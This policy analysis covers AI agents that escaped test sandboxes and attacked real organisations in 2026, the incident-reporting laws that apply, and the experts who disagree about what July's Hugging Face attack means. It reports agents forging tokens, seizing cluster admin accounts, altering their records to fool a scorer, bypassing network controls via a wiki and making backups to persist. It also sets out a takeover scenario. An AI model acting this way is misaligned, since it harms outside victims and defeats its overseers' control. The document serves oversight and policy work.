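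The argument that large obstacles remain is stronger for a leading developer's model acting on its own. The model would have to get its weights past controls that are not known to have failed at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, then find expensive hardware and keep it. AISI judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating themselves under real conditions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgment no longer reflects their skill, but the need for weights and hardware has changed much less.

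Evidence about whether models would try to replicate is mixed. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts, but Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. Those models had access to cluster-management software, where starting another copy of a busy service can be routine. The result is therefore stronger evidence that giving agents this kind of access is risky than that they want to survive.

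Developers have given autonomous replication a smaller role in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up a release. This may be reasonable for models whose weights are well guarded, but it offers no protection against open-weight models, which others can run and modify without permission.

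Smaller models also make the problem harder for defenders because they can run on more kinds of machines. A copy of a trillion-parameter model needs two expensive servers, which a cloud company might investigate. Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B is already small enough to run on the most powerful consumer graphics cards. If models of that size become as capable as OpenAI's July agents, the machines worth hijacking will include many that belong to people with no security team.

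## What laws and company rules require to be reported

A developer that finds its agents on another company's servers has to stop them and may also have to tell a government. In California, whether it must report depends mostly on whether anyone was hurt. If someone stole a leading model's weights and nobody was injured, the state's AI law would not require the developer to report the theft. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for a report of the same theft within five days.

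Some of these rules are law, while others are only proposals or promises. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 1, 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
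| EU AI Act | Law | The European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | The same | 2 to 15 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the US Congress | The Secretary of Homeland Security | 15 days |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | No incident reports among the published commitments | None |

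Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting by leading developers, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the US think tank AEI.

### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model can qualify before its release. The developer must report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident.

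| Clause | Operative words | Harm required | Exception for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | Death or bodily injury | None |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Apparently more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | None |
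| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model" | Death or bodily injury | None |
| Deception | The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" |

The catastrophe clause uses the harm described in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which also limits what conduct counts. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion threshold, according to a California Assembly analysis.

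SB 53 has no separate clause for cyber breaches. It also does not define "loss of control", but this matters little as long as the loss-of-control clause applies only after someone has been hurt.

Only the model's developer has to report. A victim such as Hugging Face does not, but any member of the public may send a report. The state keeps developers' reports out of public records. From 2027 it must give the governor and legislature an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

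The state may also learn of some failures that are not critical safety incidents, because developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, but SB 53 does not prescribe a security level like those in RAND's scale.

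### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's four definitions almost word for word, with the same harm thresholds and exception for tests. California's interpretation of them may therefore influence New York's. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also expects California's choices to matter well beyond the state.

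The main difference is the deadline, which is 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The developer can't wait to report until it has finished investigating. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

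### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". The Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to meet this duty. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines that run from the moment a provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
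- five days for "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks"
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reporting rules contain no exception for tests.

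The Code defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model or an unauthorised actor, which would include an intruder opening the files without copying them. It defines deception as behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs. Deception and loss of control have no reporting deadlines of their own, so a provider would report them only if they contributed to one of the listed outcomes.

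The Code's five-day rule could be read to exclude a theft of weights that has not yet harmed anyone. The Code does not define "serious incident", and the AI Act's definition, which takes precedence, is based on results such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The Code's drafters evidently thought such a theft counts, since they listed exfiltration separately from physical harm and property damage.

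Since August 2026, the EU has been able to put more pressure on companies that don't comply by inspecting their models, restricting the models' access to the European market and issuing fines, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, a news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026).

### How the clauses fit the five boundaries

The table matches each clause to the boundary it comes closest to protecting, since none of these rules uses the five boundaries as categories. The catastrophe clause could apply at any boundary if the harm were large enough.

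| Boundary | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | No clause of its own; the deception clause might apply | Only if an escape leads to a listed outcome |
| Network controls | An unsupervised cyberattack on outsiders, but only with catastrophic harm | Cyberattacks, within five days |
| Internal infrastructure | The deception clause, if a model subverts the developer's controls or monitoring | Serious cybersecurity breaches, within five days |
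| Weight storage | The weights clause, but only after death or injury | Exfiltration, within five days |
| The developer's power to stop the model | The loss-of-control clause, but only after death or injury | No clause of its own |

The American laws are weakest on the theft of stored weights, because the harm may come months later or never come to light. In those cases, California's weights clause would not warn the state while there was still time to look for the stolen copy.

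### The July attack under these definitions

No authority has publicly ruled on whether these rules required OpenAI to report the July attack, so the answer depends on how one reads them.

California's clauses on weights and loss of control don't seem to apply, because there is no report that the attack injured anyone. OpenAI also didn't describe any theft of weights. The agents attacked another company for days without their developer's knowledge, which might well count as a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but the loss-of-control clause also requires death or injury.

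The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is the kind of conduct the catastrophe clause describes, but nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. It would be a strain to read the clause as covering any harm from such conduct, because the size of the possible harm is part of the definition of a catastrophic risk.

The deception clause is the most likely to apply because it requires no injury. OpenAI's agents passed off their own container image as a trusted one and forged administrator tokens. But these tricks worked on software, and it is unclear whether that counts as deception "against the frontier developer". Some agents also altered records of their actions, but apparently to mislead the test's scorer rather than people.

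The exception for tests probably would not excuse OpenAI from reporting, because it covers only evaluations meant to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was meant to elicit attacks on assigned targets. It is harder to say whether the agents' behaviour showed a "materially" increased catastrophic risk. They had broken into a real company's production servers, which is strong evidence of dangerous skill, but the statute gives no way to measure the increase.

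*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, and that state senator Scott Wiener calls this a mistake. Three of the law's four clauses probably did not cover the attack, but the deception clause leaves room for doubt. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York's law would raise the same questions if a similar attack happened after the law takes effect.

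The EU Code's rule on cyberattacks fits the facts much better, because it requires no minimum amount of damage and the agents' break-in at Hugging Face was plainly a cyberattack. The main doubts are whether the break-in meets the Act's definition of a serious incident and whether the Act covers the model involved. The Act regulates companies that put models on the European market, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If it was on that market, running it without the usual safeguards would probably not exempt it, because the Code treats such versions as part of the same model.

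OpenAI realised on July 20 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If each rule applied and the deadlines ran from that day, a report would have been due by July 23 in New York, July 25 under the Code and August 4 in California. OpenAI announced the attack publicly on July 21, but an announcement does not replace a report to the right authority. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report in California because of the state's confidentiality rule.

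### How OpenAI classifies incidents

A company has to classify an event before it can apply any of these definitions. A version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from before the July attack explains how OpenAI does this. The document is also the safety framework that SB 53 requires and OpenAI's public summary for the EU Code.

OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. The AI safety plan uses broader definitions than the law does, to help staff act quickly. Staff first assess whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is. They then investigate and contain it, and check whether any law requires a report.

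This approach lets staff respond to an event without first settling its legal category. But if they misjudge the event at the start, as OpenAI's responders did in June, nobody may ever consider that category. An agent attacking its developer's network also falls under both plans, so the two teams need to agree on who takes charge.

The framework defines loss of control as the "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This includes cases where a model evades its developer's controls or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Unlike California's clause, the definition does not require anyone to have been hurt. However, OpenAI uses the definition to assess risks, not to decide what to report.

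OpenAI also divides loss-of-control risk into three tiers, from a model that deceives only when heavily prompted to one that can work alone for long periods and avoid human control. The tiers describe what a model can do, not how severe an incident is. A model in the top tier may never cause an incident, and July's agents did a great deal of damage regardless of their tier.

OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control, when it released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports this as a possible violation of SB 53. The allegation concerns a developer's duty to publish information about a new model, which is separate from the duty to report incidents.

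### A kill switch bill in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would create a federal duty to report. Unlike the state laws, it would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, and could be fined up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed.

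The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would set a harm threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, much lower than the threshold in California's catastrophe clause. The bill would also cover some incidents that cause no harm. These include interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down, hiding an action from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. A model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights would count as such a scenario. Theft of weights by a person would count only if it led to another kind of covered incident.

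These definitions would cover much of what OpenAI's agents did in July if the bill did not exempt anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, and one could argue that the agents left that environment when they reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on a structured test. California's exception is safer because it covers only behaviour that a test was designed to bring out.

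The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack. That may be why the draft's exception fits the case badly. Congress could fix this by making the exception end when a model affects a system outside the test.

The bill would also require companies to be able to stop inference and cut off users. This would protect the fifth boundary while the model runs on the developer's servers, but not if a copy runs elsewhere.

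Moran introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, before the attack. It would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

### The White House accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a set of promises at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to give oversight staff enough power to "ensure models do not hack". They also agreed to outside audits and to reviews by an independent board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

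The promise about hacking covers the sandbox and network boundaries more directly than either state law does. But neither the four commitments nor the deadlines that followed in December require companies to tell the government about an incident. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may uncover failures that a company missed or classified too leniently, but outsiders would learn of these only if someone published the findings.

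### Should companies report near misses?

The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Under the Code, companies should include data on near misses when they form a pattern connected to a serious incident. A near miss alone does not require a report, and neither state law imposes a general duty to report one.

The case for requiring such reports is that small failures often come before large ones. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the internet access in May. If reporting them had been required, the company's leaders might have learned of both before the July attack. Reports could also warn other companies, such as those that shared Irregular's test environments.

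Daniel Ho of Stanford has urged US lawmakers to combine testing before release with reporting of adverse events, so that the government and public can "learn about the technology as it evolves". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports this as an argument about harmful events in general, but the argument applies at least as well to near misses, which are more common and can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone.

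Whether regulators would receive too many reports, as one objection holds, depends almost entirely on where the law sets the threshold. In its search for signs of internet access, Anthropic marked 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and hardly any regulator could read a report on each, but the company found only four severe incidents.

Companies might also disclose less if every report could be used against them. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. A duty to report incidents only once they are discovered could penalise companies that monitor their models closely, because those that monitor less will find less to report. Such a duty also does nothing about incidents that go unnoticed, as Anthropic's did in January.

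Lawmakers can address much of this concern in how they write the reporting duty. California already keeps incident reports confidential, and companies that sign the EU Code agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A law could require a prompt, confidential report whenever an agent takes control of a system outside its sandbox or reaches the internet without permission, even if it does no harm. Companies could report blocked attempts as a periodic count. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to report the internet access its staff noticed in May, but companies would not have had to report the millions of suspicious transcripts that turned out to be harmless.

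## How incident reports confuse the boundaries

Few people will read an official incident report, because rules such as California's keep them confidential. Most people learn about incidents from headlines and company posts. Six confusions recur in these sources, and they usually make an incident sound worse than it was, though company posts sometimes make it sound less serious.

### An open connection called an escape

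Anthropic's post about the break-ins from Irregular's test environment said that Claude never deliberately tried to escape and that it reached the internet "via an open path". But CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* said that the tests should have been isolated "but the models managed to escape", and attributed this to Anthropic. Readers told of an escape will look for a broken sandbox, but at Irregular the connection was already open.

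Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) avoids confusing the boundaries. Its headline describes what the models did to other people's systems, and the story attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

In the headline of its story about the September 20 name-lookup gap, TechSpot wrote that "a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed". The first claim is defensible because the agent got past a technical limit on what it could reach, though it never left its sandbox. The second is misleading because someone who read only the headline might think OpenAI could not switch the model off. An automatic shutdown failed, but staff then stopped the run by hand.

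Loose use of the word "escape" also makes counts hard to compare. In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published two notes that seem to disagree. One says that none of the incidents it covers broke a properly configured sandbox, while the other counts at least four sandbox escapes in late July. They contradict each other only if they cover the same events and mean the same thing by an escape. The first claim fits the Irregular break-ins but would be hard to defend for OpenAI's agents, which on July 9 took over the machines hosting two sandboxes. Adding Anthropic's three July disclosures to OpenAI's one would give four, but three of those would be open connections.

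### A staged act told as a real one

In *A big week for AI denialism*, a Platformer column, the journalist Casey Newton writes that Claude Opus 4 "tried to steal and back up its own model weights" when it believed a hostile actor would retrain it. Newton adds that this happened in controlled testing, but leaves out that the weight files were fictional.

Reports can also make the reverse mistake and record real break-ins as simulated. At Irregular, Claude described real companies as parts of an exercise, so anyone who relied on the model's reasoning would have made this mistake.

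### An attempt told as a success

In September, researchers reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names to DSEwiki, a public German website, over six weeks. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports only that the agents discussed escaping, not that they did. But each message was a failure of a different boundary, the network controls, because OpenAI had meant to stop the agents from posting anything to the internet.

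TechSpot's September story also covers an attack on a US Department of Education website. Transluce, an AI research organisation, attributed it to agents apparently linked to OpenAI. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no sign that its website or databases were affected. TechSpot correctly calls the attack unsuccessful, but the same paragraph opens with a remark about daily stories of agents "going rogue and breaching an organization's systems", so a hurried reader could easily think the department was breached.

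Even a successful attack contains many failed steps. According to OpenAI, one agent running GPT-5.6 Sol executed code on a Hugging Face server during the July attack and obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider access and for stored secrets. Other agents got much further. Some altered small parts of their own action records, though the outside investigators saw none succeed in rewriting records after the fact.

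### A requested escape told as spontaneous

The clearest example is an article about Anthropic's April test of Claude Mythos Preview, published on NetEase, a Chinese web portal. In the test, a simulated user told the model to escape and email a researcher. The model did both, and it chose by itself to post details of its exploit on public websites. According to the article, the researchers expected the model to stay put, and "no one told it" to escape or send the email.

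Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) opens by saying that the model went online "without authorisation", then explains in the next paragraph that the test instructed it to attempt an escape. Specialists also mix requested and unrequested actions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* introduces a list of "reckless, deceptive, and unauthorized actions", and its first example combines the requested escape with the unrequested posting.

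The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harmful or worrying events, separates the two. Its entry's title mentions only the posting, and the text explains that the model had instructions to get around the sandbox's network restrictions.

### Access to systems told as access to weights

Newton also writes that a model able to escape its sandbox "could eventually exfiltrate its weights" and set itself up elsewhere. This may prove right, but it leaves out the obstacles posed by the storage system, the encryption keys and the size of the files. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* warns against this inference in a footnote on the April test, which says that the incident "does not demonstrate the model fully escaping containment", because the model never showed that it could reach its own weights. Anthropic also says the evaluations behind its July disclosure ran on dedicated infrastructure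 with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

Accounts of the July attack often present the boundaries as a sequence, with each one crossed before the next. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a model that got past a long series of barriers, escaped its environment and then broke out onto the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were reaching public websites on July 8, the day before any agent took over a sandbox's host.

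The evidence also doesn't support the opposite claim, that the weights were never in danger, because OpenAI hasn't said whether the secrets its agents read on July 19 could have given access to the weight storage.

### A test told as a released product

CRN's headline refers to a "Claude Autonomous Hack", and The Record's is *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. Neither headline is false, but neither specifies a particular model or setup, so a company that uses Claude might conclude that the product it pays for has been breaking into businesses.

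Two of the three models in Anthropic's July disclosure, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were versions of products, and the third was for internal research. All three ran without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring, but they had kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic sometimes tests. Anthropic later found that Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and that the classifiers for Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two.

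Those are a company's tests of its own safeguards on incidents it already knew about. Some of the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic disclosed in October also came from ordinary internal work, such as the statistics project. Reduced safeguards therefore explain much about the summer's incidents, but that doesn't mean released models always stay within their limits.

### When a mild label hides what the model did

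"Misconfiguration" correctly describes how Claude got online at Irregular, but not what it did afterwards. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work each. Anthropic first reported that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a company's database. In its September assessment, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

The description of Mythos 5 also changed. The September version specifies that the model tried to pay for a phone number by using credentials for online payment processors and looking for cryptocurrency. The model then published three versions of its malicious package. Several times, when it saw signs that the internet was real, it reasoned that its next step would work whether or not the environment was a simulation.

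"Misconfiguration" is a reasonable word for the open connection, but it is misleading as a description of the whole incident, because readers may assume that closing the connection solves the problem. A fair one-sentence summary would be that testers left the internet connected by mistake and the model used it to attack real organisations.

The term "sanctioned access" can be just as misleading. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the agents had permission to use the internet, but not to use a token that another lab's agent had left exposed.

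### Ten questions for any report

A reader can catch most of these confusions by checking whether a report answers ten questions.

1. Which boundary did the agent or intruder cross?
2. How did it open: through an exploit, a misconfiguration or access that the operators had granted?
3. Was the target real?
4. Who started it: a tester, an outsider or the model itself?
5. Which safeguards were on?
6. What access did the agent or intruder actually gain?
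7. Did anyone or anything reach the weights?
8. What persisted afterwards, such as accounts, stolen keys or a running copy?
9. How did it end?
10. Who verified the account?

The table applies them to seven of the main episodes of 2026, all involving a model acting through tools. "Unknown" means the published accounts don't settle the question.

| Question | Mythos Preview test, April | German wiki, around June | Hugging Face, July 8–13 | OpenAI's cluster, July 19 | Claude at Irregular, from January | UK AISI test, July | Name lookups, September 20 |
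|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Network limits of a sandbox | Network controls | Sandbox, network controls, package service | Internal infrastructure | Network controls | None; internet access was allowed | Network controls |
| How it opened | Exploit | Unknown | Exploits | Exploits and a stolen key | Misconfiguration | Sanctioned access | Gap in filtering |
| Real target? | Real internet, no victim reported | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though prompts called it a simulation | Simulated targets, but also real outsiders | Yes, a public chatbot |
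| Who started it | Testers asked for the escape; the model chose to post | Agents | Agents in a hacking test | Agents in a hacking test | Claude in a hacking test | Agents in a hacking test | An agent in training |
| Safeguards | Unknown | Unknown | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Monitoring worked; automatic stop failed |
| Access gained | Broad internet access | Posting on a public site | 41 production workers, four code repositories | Administrator control, 956 secrets | Outside organisations' systems and data | Outside accounts and services | A chatbot's answers |
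| Weights reached? | No | Unknown | Unknown; no theft reported | Unknown; no theft reported | No, according to Anthropic | Unknown | No |
| What persisted | Public posts | Wiki pages | Scripts, credentials, a copied signing key | 22 administrator accounts, until staff removed them | A malicious package, for about an hour | Unknown | Unknown |
| How it ended | Unknown | Unknown; an administrator deleted pages | Many agents stopped, cause unknown; Hugging Face locked out the rest | Staff stopped the runs | One model stopped itself; otherwise unclear | The institute stopped the tests | Staff stopped the run |
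| Who verified it | Anthropic only | Outside researchers; OpenAI acknowledged it | OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood | OpenAI; CrowdStrike checked key findings | Anthropic; METR agreed to investigate | The institute, OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI only |

Reports of the wiki case have the most gaps. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that researchers found related traffic from a ChatGPT service that fetches web pages. This suggests how the posts got out but doesn't prove it. Pages that an agent writes on someone else's website can also remain after the agent stops running. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup with a name starting with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

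The last row matters as much as the others because "verified" can mean very different things. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists weaknesses in the evidence that METR and Redwood received about the events of July. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and could check their method against only 20 that OpenAI supplied. They had no transcripts from July 19, so the takeover of OpenAI's cluster received much less outside scrutiny than the attack on Hugging Face.

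Some commenters on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* reject the word "independent" altogether, on the grounds that OpenAI set the questions, could remove text and can decline to invite the investigators next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their report is still the best outside check on any of the seven episodes, but "outside investigators with limited access" would be a more accurate description than "independent".

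### How big a step was July?

People who agree on the facts about July disagree about how to interpret them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, is among the most alarmed. Before the investigation, Cotra had assumed that a few agents broke out separately to steal an answer key, and was surprised by how many had cooperated.

Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* compares the July incident with the best-known cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or open a file of answers. Compared with those cases, Cotra writes, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI ...". The figure is a personal impression of how close the incident came to a takeover, not a probability of one, and Cotra doesn't explain how to measure it.

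Cotra argues that another jump of similar size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of this within about six months of August 2026. The agents could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they might come to control the company and the development of later models. Governments and armies might by then depend on those models. The six-month forecast covers only the ability to keep a hidden operation running, not the later steps.

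In this scenario, the weights could stay on machines the developer owns, but the developer could no longer find or stop everything running on them. A report that covers only whether a model copied itself out would omit this loss of control.

In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, also worries that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than humans. The agents joined the message board quickly, which supports his point about speed. The evidence that they coordinate better is mixed, because they also got in one another's way.

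Other experts see a more familiar kind of failure. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says the system cheated to do what it was asked but has "not gone rogue." Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks OpenAI did not isolate or monitor the test well. Tech Policy Press' *The real lesson of OpenAI's rogue agent isn't alignment* argues that companies need to secure agents together, much as they have long cooperated to run the internet. Commenting on the Irregular incidents in PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, wants operators to decide what authority an agent has and which actions need approval.

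Several people take a position in between. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, called the testing normal but faulted the isolation. He still expects people to look back on July as a turning point, because models can now do real damage when a test goes wrong.

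Newton also quotes less careful dismissals from social media users, who called the attack a marketing stunt or said that software without intentions is nothing to worry about. But a company gains little from publicly losing track of its models while they break into a business partner, and credentials an agent has taken are compromised whether or not it has intentions. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, adds that a developer can be fully responsible for models it doesn't fully control.

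The security reading better explains how the July incident happened, since OpenAI could have closed the route through its package service. But it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that many recognised as outside their task, and stronger barriers may not keep working. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls securing test environments alone a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will soon be much better at finding security holes. OpenAI's October campaign against its own virtual machines partly supports this, although the agents had inside information.

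Cotra's argument is weakest where it moves from cheating on a test to hiding from people. The agents in July discussed their plans on a shared board and aimed their deception at an automated scorer. Cotra concedes that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had focused on human investigators. That is possible, but the agents' behavior in July is not a test of it. Anthropic's newer models also took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in a simulated version of its incident, which is modest evidence that models need not behave worse as they improve.

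More evidence about why the model acted as it did would narrow the disagreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and to remove parts of that data to see how the model's behaviour changes. If the tendency to beat the scorer came mainly from a few badly designed training tasks, developers could remove those tasks, but a tendency that came from rewarding persistence in general would be much harder to remove, because persistence also makes agents useful.
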